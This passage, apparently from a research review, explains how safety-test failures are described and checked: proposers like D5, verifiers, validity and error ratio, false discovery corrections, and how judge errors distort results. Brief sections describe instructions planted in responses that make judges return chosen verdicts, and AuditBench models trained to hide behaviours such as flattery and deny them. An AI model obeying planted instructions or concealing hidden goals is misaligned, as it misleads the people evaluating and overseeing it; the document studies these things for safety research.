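Zhong and colleagues ran D5 on all of OpenD5 and got 3,296 discoveries. Checking them with crowdworkers was expensive, so the researchers picked 21 that were relevant, easy for a layperson to judge, and likely to pass a test on fewer than 200 texts. The check cost about $1,500 and used texts the system had never seen. Thirteen of the 21 passed at a false discovery rate of 10 percent, which means that on average no more than a tenth of those kept should be false.

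We can't use these 13 to estimate what share of the 3,296 discoveries are true, because the researchers chose to test ones that looked likely to pass. Eight of the 21 they tested failed anyway, though some of those may be true and have needed more texts to pass. The weakest of the 13, about disasters and crimes in news headlines, was counted as passing with a p-value of 0.0703, although the usual formula for 21 tests sets the limit for a thirteenth discovery at about 0.062.

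For the 13 discoveries, the verifier's estimates of validity had a rank correlation of 71 percent with the human estimates. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 30 and 90 percent. The verifier's estimates were too high in every case, averaging 0.29 when the human average was 0.12. For "uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling", the verifier's estimate was 0.45 and the human estimate was 0.09. The gap was smallest for two concrete topics, the coronavirus and family.

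Part of the gap may come from the rating scale, since a crowdworker's "likely yes" counts as only 0.75, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Even so, the verifier's figures are better for ranking descriptions than for estimating the size of a difference.

### Comparing the errors of two models

D5's closest experiment to a safety test compared the errors of two models, one trained on MNLI and the other on SNLI, the two datasets of sentence pairs from the previous section. Both models were tested on examples from MNLI. Group A contained the examples that only the MNLI model got right, and group B those that only the SNLI model got right. D5 reported that group B more often "has an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech". The human estimate of validity was 0.08, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

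The paper contradicts itself about what this means. By its definition of the groups, the SNLI model did better on informal text, but it then explains the result by saying that MNLI covers more genres, which made the MNLI model better on such text. Either the definition or the explanation must be reversed. A reader could not spot the mistake from the predicate alone, because "has an informal tone" sounds equally plausible as a description of either group. In a safety report, the same mistake would lead developers to fix prompts that the model already handles well.

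A second comparison worked better. The task was to decide whether a statement supports or undermines a claim, and the researchers used only statements whose correct label was "undermining". The statements that GPT-3 Curie got wrong and a rival model got right more often used "language that is positive or uplifting", with a human validity of 0.12. The researchers suggest that Curie took "undermining" to mean negative in tone. Because every statement had the same correct label, the difference couldn't simply reflect which label was correct. Analyzing harmful and harmless requests separately has the same benefit in a safety test.

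Safety teams could use the same design to compare two versions of a model, putting prompts that only the old version failed in one group and prompts that only the new version failed in the other. Any predicate found this way describes a correlation and may not name the cause of the failures. Researchers applied D5 to model errors again in 2025, and the results are in a later section.

### Training a proposer on its own best guesses

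The researchers also tried to train a better proposer without giving it correct answers. Checking a description is easier than thinking of one, so a model can write several, score them itself, and learn from the best.

The researchers could not fine-tune text-davinci-003, so they used Flan-T5 on much smaller problems, each with two groups of four texts. The model wrote eight hypotheses for each problem and rated how well each one separated the two groups. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 30,000 such problems to produce the highest-rated hypothesis.

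On new problems, average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own ratings and from 0.07 to 0.10 by crowdworkers' ratings. The second gain was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but only a fifth as large as the first. The model apparently learned mostly to write hypotheses that it would rate highly itself. Anyone who trains a proposer against a verifier therefore needs a separate check, by people or by a different model. The training also rewarded only validity, not relevance to a goal.

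### Repetition, expert knowledge and single predicates

D5 often returned discoveries that were nearly the same. For one set of airline reviews, it returned one about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff. In a preliminary trial on Wikipedia text, the researchers wrote two to four valid hypotheses for each pair of groups, while text-davinci-003 generated four to six, about a third of which were variations on another hypothesis. Measuring validity and relevance does not penalise this repetition, so an analyst with ten descriptions of failing prompts may have only six or seven different ones.

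Crowdworkers also lack the knowledge to judge some predicates. The researchers give the example of whether a drug report "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms", which takes medical training to judge reliably. This problem would come up often in safety tests on chemistry, biology or computer security, where a layperson may not see, for example, that a prompt asks for a step in making a nerve agent.

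The third limit is that each discovery is a single predicate, judged on its own. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, went beyond this by fitting several predicates at once. Applied to a safety test, their classification model would amount to

log-odds that prompt x fails = b + w1·h1(x) + w2·h2(x) + … + wK·hK(x),

where each h is 1 if the predicate is true of the prompt and 0 otherwise, and each weight w gives the predicate's effect with the others held fixed. The method first finds directions in a numerical representation of the texts that help predict the outcome, then asks a language model to put each direction into words. It repeatedly drops the predicate that contributes least and searches for a better one. This discourages repetition, because a paraphrase of a predicate already in the model adds almost nothing.

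The method has been used to find kinds of request on which one language model does better than another, and users can steer it towards a chosen kind of property. But the formula above only adds predicates together, so if a model fails only when a prompt is both in Chinese and about family roles, a single predicate still has to describe both conditions.

A stated goal can also help when analysing the failing prompts alone. In *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (2023), the user states how to group a set of texts, and the system describes each group it forms. One example groups comments on a summarising program's mistakes by the reason for each mistake. A safety team could group failing prompts by the trick each one uses, then compare the failing and passing prompts that share a trick.

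## How is a description checked against safety data?

A proposer's descriptions are guesses until someone counts how many failing and passing prompts each one fits. The conclusion depends on which measure the analyst uses to rank the descriptions and on how often the judge and the verifier make mistakes.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 2,000 harmful requests, the target model answers 400 and refuses 1,600, so 20 percent of the prompts fail. The proposer suggests two predicates, "sets the request in a story" and "asks about nerve agents". We assume for now that every label is correct.

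| | Sets the request in a story | Asks about nerve agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failing prompts that fit | 120 of 400 | 12 of 400 |
| Passing prompts that fit | 160 of 1,600 | 2 of 1,600 |
| Validity | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Coverage | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Error ratio | 0.75 | 6 |
| Failure rate among prompts that fit | 43% | 86% |

Coverage and the error ratio come from *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to decide which of a model's weaknesses are worth teaching to its users. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description, and the error ratio is the number of failures divided by the number of passes among the prompts that fit it. One sentence of the paper swaps the names of the "wrong" and "correct" subsets, but its formulas match these definitions. If the error ratio is r, the failure rate is r/(1 +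 r), so a ratio of 0.75 means that 43 percent of the matching prompts fail.

Validity is coverage minus the share of passing prompts that fit, so a rare predicate always scores low. An analyst who ranks by validity will put nerve agents near the bottom of the list, even though the model answers six of every seven questions about them. Validity is a good guide to what most failures have in common. To find rare, severe problems, the analyst also has to sort by failure rate and judge how bad each kind of failure would be, because none of these measures accounts for severity.

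Despite the low validity, there is strong evidence that questions about nerve agents fail unusually often. If they failed at the ordinary rate of 20 percent, the chance of 12 or more failures among 14 would be less than one in four million. The exact failure rate is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 96 percent.

Ranking by error ratio alone has the opposite fault, since a predicate that fits one failure and no passes has an infinite ratio. Stringham and colleagues therefore look for groups that score high on both measures. They treat an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as high enough, but say that the right cut-off depends on the use, and that one error in four might justify a warning in medical diagnosis. The cut-off also has to suit the overall failure rate. When they applied 0.5 to GPT-3.5-turbo's answers in the mathematics part of MMLU,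 a collection of exam questions unrelated to safety, the model was wrong so often that every subject exceeded the cut-off, so it did not separate weak subjects from strong ones. In the invented test, the error ratio for all prompts together is 0.25, and a predicate is more informative the further its own ratio exceeds this.

### Ruling out chance

Even a predicate unrelated to failure will usually be slightly more common in one group than the other, and some of these chance differences pass a significance test. If an analyst tests 60 such predicates and accepts every one with p below 0.05, about three will be accepted. The chance of accepting at least one is about 95 percent if the tests are independent.

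The simplest remedy is to divide the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/60, or about 0.0008 (D5's fixed cut-off of 0.001 was almost as strict). This guards against even one false finding, but it also discards many true ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which two statisticians published in 1995, instead limits the false discovery rate. The analyst chooses a tolerable rate q, sorts the m candidates from the smallest p to the largest, and finds the largest k for which

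p(k) ≤ (k/m) × q.

The analyst then accepts the first k candidates as findings. With 60 candidates and q = 0.05, the limits for the first five are 0.0008, 0.0017, 0.0025, 0.0033 and 0.0042. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0021, 0.0030 and 0.0090, and all the others are above 0.05. The analyst accepts four candidates, whereas the stricter rule would have kept two.

The number m must count every candidate the analyst tested, including the unsuccessful ones. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) compared how four open models respond to 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. Dahir also broke the results down by seven harm categories, but called these figures exploratory because each category had only 10 to 20 requests and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

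These corrections fail on the prompts that the proposer has read. Suppose it reads 50 failing and 50 passing prompts, which vary in 1,000 independent properties, each true of 20 percent of both groups in the full test. By chance, the property with the largest gap in this sample will typically have an apparent validity of about 0.26, higher than that of the story predicate. The property's p-value on the same 100 prompts will be around 0.0006, low enough to pass the strict cut-off for 60 tests. Correcting for 60 tests is too weak because the proposer has in effect searched 1,000 properties. On prompts that the proposer has not read, the property's expected validity is zero.

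D5 only partly avoids the overlap found in the 2022 system. Zhong and colleagues reserved texts for the human check, but they ran the automatic significance test on the same half of the texts that the proposer's samples came from.

A random split is also unreliable if the test contains several versions of one request, as the *Thomson* suite does. If the proposer reads one version and the verifier checks another, the check is not really on new material. All versions of a request should go into the same half, and the analyst shouldn't count them as independent evidence. Holding prompts out also makes estimates less precise. With half of the invented test held out, the 95 percent interval for the story predicate's validity runs from about 0.13 to 0.27.

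### What random errors do

The calculations so far take every label as correct. In practice the judge mislabels some responses, and the verifier misreads some prompts.

Let a be the share of labelled failures that really passed, and b the share of labelled passes that really failed. Let the predicate be true of a share t_F of the real failures and t_P of the real passes. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the predicate, then

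share among labelled failures = (1 − a)t_F + a·t_P

share among labelled passes = (1 − b)t_P + b·t_F.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed validity = (1 − a − b)(t_F − t_P) = (1 − a − b) × true validity.

Suppose that in the invented test, 80 of the 400 labelled failures really passed and 80 of the 1,600 labelled passes really failed. Then a is 0.20 and b is 0.05, so the story predicate's validity falls from 0.20 to 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15.

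The verifier's errors also lower validity. Let s be the chance that it answers yes when the predicate is true of a prompt, and f the chance that it answers yes when the predicate is false. In a group where the predicate is true of a share t, the verifier answers yes for a share f + (s − f)t. The first f cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's share from the other's, so the errors multiply validity by (s − f). With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the story predicate's validity falls further, from 0.15 to about 0.13.

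Errors of this kind shrink a real difference but can't create one where none exists. They distort the other measures more. The story predicate's error ratio falls from 0.75 to about 0.47, just below the cut-off that Stringham and colleagues used. The nerve-agent predicate is affected much more. It is true of 14 prompts, but the verifier marks about 112 as matches, because it wrongly accepts 5 percent of the other 1,986, or about 99. The apparent failure rate drops from 86 percent to 25 percent, which makes a serious weakness look like an ordinary topic. With so few matches, the easiest solution is for a person to read them all.

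### Errors that depend on the predicate

The formula holds only if the judge's mistakes are equally common whether or not a prompt fits the predicate. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 invented prompts are in Swahili and fail at the same rate as the rest, so 40 fail and 160 pass. "Is in Swahili" then has a true validity of zero. Suppose also that the judge makes no mistakes in other languages but labels a quarter of the passing Swahili prompts as failures. The labels then show 80 Swahili prompts among 440 failures and 120 among 1,560 passes. The observed validity is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, and the apparent failure rate in Swahili is 40 percent, twice the rate elsewhere. The same false finding will appear in held-out prompts, because the judge makes the same mistake on them, and a larger test will make it look more certain.

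Human labels can correct it if the analyst collects them in the right places. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For safety labels it becomes

true failure rate = (observed rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1),

where q1 is the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures and q0 the share of real passes that it labels as passes. For the Swahili prompts q0 is 0.75 and q1 is 1, so the formula gives (0.40 + 0.75 − 1)/0.75 = 0.20, the right answer. If the analyst instead measures q0 once, over all languages, it comes out at 0.975. The corrected rates are then 38.5 percent for Swahili and 17.9 percent for the rest, and the false gap is slightly wider than before. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested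 newer estimators that get more precision from the same number of human labels, but the labels still have to represent both groups.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data, though on exam questions rather than safety prompts. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at recognising which answers were correct for Gemma than for Qwen, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of human labels increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A different estimator, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma about 15 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large a gap.

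The verifier can create false differences too. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) replaced human labels with model labels in 37 social science annotation tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, the same question a verifier helps to answer. In about 26 percent of the cases where human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one. Random labels did so in only 8 percent, so the model's errors must have been related to the groups. At GPT-4o's rate, about 16 of 60 useless candidates would pass at p = 0.05, rather than the expected three. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction would not prevent this, because it assumes the p-values are valid.

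Careful prompting hardly helped, and trying several prompts made false positives more likely. Across 18 models and several wordings of each task, at least one combination of model and wording gave a false significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses where humans found no difference. An analyst should therefore fix the verifier and its prompt before looking at any results. Using only 100 human labels cut false positives to around 10 percent but missed more real differences. This suits the last step of a safety analysis, when few predicates remain and people can label some held-out prompts for each.

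### How reliable are safety judges?

Recent judges usually agree with people on plain harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people classified 100 responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, and GPT-5.5 gave the same label to 95. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that take sound and images, the majority vote of five judges matched the majority of three people on 89.6 percent of "harmful" labels. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports weaker agreement between GPT-4o and bilingual reviewers in South Asian languages, with a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

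Judges do far worse on responses to attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, put both plainly and through several attacks. It kept only responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and considered 1,437 (22 percent) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. If these responses were the labelled failures in a safety test, *a* would be 0.78, and even with no errors among the passes, every validity would shrink to about a fifth of its true value.

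Judges should do better than that in ordinary tests, because one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag a harmless response. The researchers also tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Their average accuracy was below 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. These judges were older, specialised models, and the responses had all passed the first judge's filter, so they were probably harder to classify than usual. Adding more judges was not a reliable fix, because for some requests almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

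When comparing failing and passing prompts, the kind of mistake a judge makes matters as much as the number. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared a judge's labels with people's on 500 responses. The judge called 43 safe responses unsafe and 3 unsafe ones safe. These counts put a at about 0.19 and b at about 0.01, so random errors at these rates would cut validity by only a fifth. But in all 43 false alarms, the model refused and then explained the danger or suggested something safer. Li and colleagues found that 39 percent of refusals now include such substantive help, and that it is least common for sexual and violent requests. With a judge like the one in *SARSteer*, topics that draw long, helpful refusals would appear to cause failures.

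The opposite error occurs when the failure of interest is a needless refusal. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects answers about culture, people checked 500 responses that a small Gemma model had labelled as refusals, and 27 percent contained a real answer surrounded by hedging. Such labels would make any topic on which a model hedges seem to provoke refusals. The study's main finding still held after the researchers corrected the labels.

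The choice of judge can affect the results more than the responses do. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) had four judges check confirmed refusals for social bias. Two Gemma judges flagged 69 to 99 percent of them as biased, a Llama judge flagged 9 to 14 percent, and a Mistral judge flagged at most 2 percent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Part of any difference in results between those topics may therefore come from the judge.

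Such errors often depend on the language of the response, but not always. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges typically agreed with people on more than 85 percent of responses to requests for misinformation, but agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. By contrast, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a judge with a person's blind labels on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and found the judge about equally reliable in all three. A simple keyword detector in the same study labelled fewer than 1 percent of responses unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones.

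### Responses that are neither failures nor passes

A weak model may produce text that neither refuses nor helps. Dahir's judge could label a response "unclear", and often did for the multilingual model Aya-23-8B. In English, the model refused 83 requests and complied with 17. In Somali, it refused 5 and complied with 4, and the other 91 responses were unclear.

The validity of "is in Somali" depends heavily on how these counts are scored. It is 0.79 if every response that isn't a refusal counts as a failure, −0.35 if only compliance counts as a failure and everything else as a pass, and 0.13 if the analyst leaves out the unclear responses, though that last figure is based on only nine Somali responses. Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts, and Aya was helpful on only 2 percent of them. Much of the apparent safety problem is therefore that the model can barely use the language.

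The same thing happens in other languages with little training data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o judged roughly 315 responses in each of ten languages and labelled 94 in Swahili and 139 in Javanese "invalid", but none in English. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, likewise found that refusal rates alone did not explain which of four models was safest. An analyst should decide how to treat unclear responses before the comparison, and report how many there are in each group.

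### When models refuse to label, or follow the text they are labelling

Judges and verifiers have their own safety training and sometimes decline to label harmful text. Dahir's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined 34 of 800 responses, 12 in English and 22 in Somali, and Dahir labelled those by hand. GPT-5.5 failed to label 17 of the 3,200 responses that Li and colleagues collected. When they tried Claude Opus 4.8 on their 100 checked examples, the provider's filter blocked five, which came from requests about malware, weapons and mass violence.

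These numbers are small, but the missing labels cluster on the most dangerous subjects. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when models were asked to rewrite hateful text to remove the hate. The inputs they refused were generally more toxic than average. In the invented test, losing the 14 prompts about nerve agents would remove the most serious finding, whereas losing 17 prompts at random would change nothing. Recording a verifier's refusal as "no" is just as harmful, because the predicate will then seem false of the prompts it was meant to describe.

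Text inside an item can also mislead the model that reads it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites experiments in which instructions planted in a response made judges return a chosen verdict whatever the content, and others in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent. Verifiers face the same risk because they read the prompts, and many safety prompts contain instructions meant to override a model's rules. The failing group is likely to contain more of the instructions that work, so a verifier that follows them will make more mistakes on failing prompts than on passing ones, which can create a false difference between the groups.

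Analysts can catch much of this by accepting only "yes" or "no" from the verifier and recording anything else as missing. If more labels are missing from one group than the other, people should label the prompts that lack them. A verifier that follows an embedded instruction may still return a well-formed "yes", so people also need to check a sample of its "yes" and "no" answers, drawn separately from the failing and the passing prompts.

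## How well do proposers recover failure patterns that are already known?

A verifier can show that a description is true, but not that the proposer found the descriptions that matter most. To test whether it did, researchers need failures whose patterns they already know. Stringham and colleagues ran the most direct test, using mathematics problems and exam questions rather than safety prompts. A failure in their data is a question that the target model answered wrongly.

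In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people which exam questions GPT-3.5-turbo tends to get wrong, hoping that they would stop relying on it for those questions. The lessons did not make people more accurate when they worked with the model. To find out why, Stringham and colleagues asked whether the model's errors had any patterns worth teaching, whether existing methods could find them, and whether accuracy was the right measure of success.

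### Where the known patterns come from

MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. The exam questions in MMLU have subject labels. The researchers count a labelled group as a known failure pattern if its error ratio is at least 0.5.

The number of patterns depends heavily on the target model. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o has one pattern, which covers 11.2 percent of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo has five, which cover 37.6 percent. Three Claude models have four to seven each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model tested on MMLU, has five patterns in mathematics and two in health.

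For both OpenAI models, most MathCAMPS errors therefore lie outside the known patterns. Some may follow patterns that the curriculum labels don't capture, but a method gets no credit for finding one. The researchers also excluded a standard with zero accuracy because its error ratio was such an outlier. If those problems stayed in the data given to the methods, a correct description of the worst failure would have received no credit.

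### Four ways to look for them

All four methods use a 2024 version of GPT-4o to write the descriptions. The researchers gave each method the number of patterns to find, which an analyst would not normally know.

The simplest method gives GPT-4o all the questions that the target model got wrong and asks for a list of descriptions that covers as many of them as possible. The stated goal is to find what distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, but the prompt includes no questions that the target model got right. The second method, D5, compares failures with passes. The researchers replaced its old verifier with GPT-4o as well.

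The other two methods begin by grouping similar questions. IntegrAI, by Mozannar and colleagues, looks for clusters with many errors. A language model then describes each cluster and revises the description using examples from outside it. The second method uses Mapper graphs, a technique from topology, to divide the questions into small overlapping clusters, and merges neighbouring clusters as long as this raises the product of coverage and error ratio. GPT-4o then describes each merged cluster from its failures alone, although the passes help to select the clusters.

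### How the methods scored

A second model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Recall is the average, across known patterns, of the best rating each one received. For the standard on multiplying and dividing fractions, "contains a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division" got a 4, while a description that stressed adding and subtracting fractions got a 2. After reading examples, the researchers judged that descriptions rated 4 are usually detailed enough to teach, but that those rated 3 often leave out something important and can mislead.

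o3-mini's ratings agreed well with a person's, with a weighted kappa of 0.838. The researchers checked this agreement only for the failures-only method, so they would not have noticed if o3-mini rated D5-style descriptions more harshly than a person would.

The first number in each table cell is recall when the method received only the questions. The second is recall when it also received the target model's chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that led to its answers.

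| Data and target model (known patterns) | Failures only | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o (1) | 3.00 / 3.67 | 2.67 / 1.33 | 3.00 / 3.00 | none |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo (5) | 3.67 / 3.13 | 2.40 / 2.80 | 3.13 / 2.80 | 3.00 / 3.53 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude Sonnet (7) | 2.86 / 3.48 | 3.29 / 2.81 | 3.00 / 2.71 | 3.62 / 3.09 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude Opus (4) | 3.92 / 3.00 | 3.33 / 2.42 | 3.00 / 3.25 | 3.67 / 3.33 |
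| MathCAMPS, Claude Haiku (7) | 3.66 / 3.86 | 3.43 / 3.00 | 3.05 / 2.91 | 3.00 / 3.43 |
| MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5-turbo (5) | 4.47 / 4.40 | 2.93 / 2.93 | 2.40 / 3.07 | 4.53 / 3.80 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5-turbo (2) | 3.50 / 2.17 | 2.83 / 1.50 | 2.67 / 2.83 | 1.67 / 1.83 |

Without chains of thought, the failures-only method scored between 2.86 and 4.47, and D5 scored between 2.40 and 3.43. D5 scored higher only for Claude Sonnet. The failures-only method averaged 3.6 over the seven settings, and D5 averaged 3.0.

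The evidence for a real gap is weaker than it looks from the table. The paper's margins of error come from running o3-mini three times, so they don't measure how much recall would change if GPT-4o wrote new descriptions. Five of the seven settings also use the same problems, so the settings are not independent. Even if they were, one of two equally good methods would win at least six of the seven about one time in eight.

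Adding chains of thought lowered recall in 15 of the 27 comparisons, raised it in 10 and left it unchanged in 2. D5 was affected most, with recall falling in five of its seven settings and rising in one. Where recall fell, the descriptions tended to mention how complex a problem was or how many steps it took, instead of its topic. A description such as "takes many steps" may capture a real difference between failures and passes, but it would score badly here because the known patterns are all topics.

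### Do passing examples help?

The experiment was not designed to test whether showing a proposer the passes helps. The two methods also differ in several other ways, which could explain why the passes look useless or even harmful in the table.

One problem with recall is that a description can score well by naming the topic of a known pattern, even if it also fits many passes. In the paper's example, o3-mini compares "requires addition of fractions" with the four known patterns for Claude Opus, which all involve fractions, and rates the matches 3, 2, 3 and 3. That single description would get a recall of 2.75, more than D5 got with four descriptions and chains of thought.

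The mathematics part of MMLU shows the problem most clearly. All five subjects there count as known patterns, so a proposer can do well by listing what the questions are about, without learning which ones fail. This is also the only setting where any method averaged 4 or more. A description has positive validity only if its error ratio is higher than that of the whole set. The five subjects can't all be above their own average, so unless their ratios are identical, at least one is less common among the failures than among the passes. D5 ranks by validity and should reject that subject, but doing so lowers its recall. The gap between the two methods is largest in this setting, at 1.5 points. Excluding this setting shrinks the average gap from 0.6 to about 0.4, so it explains only part of the difference.

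Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, measured precision as well as recall, using invented results for an imaginary model on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They chose ten weaknesses and gave the model a 70 percent chance of solving a problem that involved none of them, 14 percent if it involved one, and 2.8 percent if it involved two. Each method then produced ten descriptions of weaknesses. Recall was the share of problems with a given weakness that fit at least one description, averaged over the weaknesses. Precision was the share of problems fitting a given description that had at least one of the chosen weaknesses, averaged over the descriptions.

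| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting problems into 20 skills and picking the worst | 0.998 | 0.35 |
| Proposer that reads 50 failures and 50 passes | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| EvalTree, which splits skills into narrower ones and tests each | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The methods' ranking by precision is the exact reverse of their ranking by recall. The proposer, a GPT-4o adaptation of the 2022 system, wrote broad descriptions. One planted weakness was solving equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. Its closest description was about "the properties of polynomials and their roots", which covers the weakness but also many problems that the model had no special trouble with.

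So a proposer can have high recall and still write poor descriptions, and showing it passing prompts as well as failures does not guarantee precise ones. In a run on real results from Llama 3.1 8B, two of the ten weaknesses the proposer listed were skills on which the model did better than its overall 48.7 percent. Zeng and colleagues did not test a proposer that saw only failures, so their results don't show whether including passes improved precision.

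The methods that Stringham and colleagues compared also received different amounts of data. The failures-only method received every failure at once, while D5 received only samples and could write at most 20 candidates, a third of its usual number. These differences are documented, but it is an inference that they lowered D5's score. Another possible explanation, also an inference, is that D5 scores each description separately and tends to repeat itself, while the failures-only prompt is for a list that covers all the failures together, and a more varied list improves recall when there are several patterns to find.

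A fair test would give the same proposer the same failures, once with the passes and once without, and measure both precision and recall. Until someone runs that test, the table supports only the narrower conclusion that a model that reads all the failures together is an easy source of candidates. An analyst can add these to the candidates from D5 and let the verifier reject any that fit the passes equally well. In a safety test, the verifier would probably have to reject many, such as "asks for something harmful".

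### Can people use the descriptions?

Stringham and colleagues also tested whether descriptions help people predict when a model will fail. They recruited 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, after a pilot with crowdworkers produced careless answers and misunderstandings. For each of 20 MMLU questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered the same questions again. The descriptions came from the 2023 study, so the results don't show which of the four methods produces the most useful ones.

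Eighteen of the 20 people made better predictions after the teaching, and the average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points on average, and those with it improved by 11. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without being taught.

Much of the gain may come from how the researchers scored some questions. Five of the 20 questions appear to have matched none of the taught descriptions. The right response to these was apparently "uncertain", which people had no way of knowing before they learned the descriptions. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0 to 63 percent. If the overall score includes them, they added about 16 points to it, which is most of the average gain.

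Results on the other questions varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13 to 87 percent on global facts and from 60 to 92 percent on elementary mathematics, but it fell on four subjects:

| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |

None of the taught descriptions mentioned these subjects. The researchers think people stretched the descriptions to fit them. One description was that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and people seem to have applied it to moral scenarios, where the model often fails. Another was that the model does badly on quantitative calculations, and people seem to have applied it to statistics and machine learning. A vague description of safety failures could mislead developers in the same way, for example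 when they choose new training prompts to match it.

### What is known about safety prompts

No published study appears to test whether a proposer can recover a known difference between failing and passing safety prompts. The accuracy figures for these methods come from other kinds of text and may not carry over to safety prompts. In MathCAMPS and MMLU, for example, answers are easier to mark than responses to those prompts, and every known pattern is a single topic.

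The closest safety test gives an AI agent a model to question instead of two groups of prompts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to it. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so the measure, like recall, did not penalise wrong guesses.

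With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Its best result was 58.0 percent, with a tool in which a second model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the responses together. Without the second model, the same technique did no better than ordinary chat, so the agent's success depended heavily on how varied its evidence was. It also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations.

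In one version, the agent could also read 50 saved conversations that another auditing system had selected as the most concerning or bizarre. This is the closest equivalent to reading the results of a finished safety test. Overall success fell slightly, to 30.9 percent, but the effect differed by behaviour. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified the animal welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the conversations came from a narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities for sabotage. A proposer is limited in the same way because it can't describe a failure that the test prompts never trigger.

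In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) listed the topics an open model refuses and checked the list against the model's published safety training data. The list included about five-sixths of the 36 topics in that data. They built it by questioning the model rather than by comparing prompts.

In a related test from fairness research, *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked a language model what might influence other models' decisions on job, loan and university applications. This proposer read only 30 applications per task and never saw the decisions. The system then tested each suggestion on hundreds or thousands of applications to find which ones affected decisions. It rediscovered biases that earlier researchers had found by hand, including gender and race biases. Some were small, such as a preference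 for women in hiring of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Because the proposer could suggest these factors from general knowledge, tests with known patterns may make proposers look better than they would on unfamiliar ones.

A planted test on safety prompts would be fairly easy to build with Zeng and colleagues' approach. Researchers could take an existing safety suite, choose a combination such as "is in Swahili and asks for a table", and label matching prompts as failures 40 percent of the time and all others 5 percent. They could then add judging errors at realistic rates and measure how often each method finds the combination and how many false descriptions it also returns.

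## How can passing examples sharpen a description?

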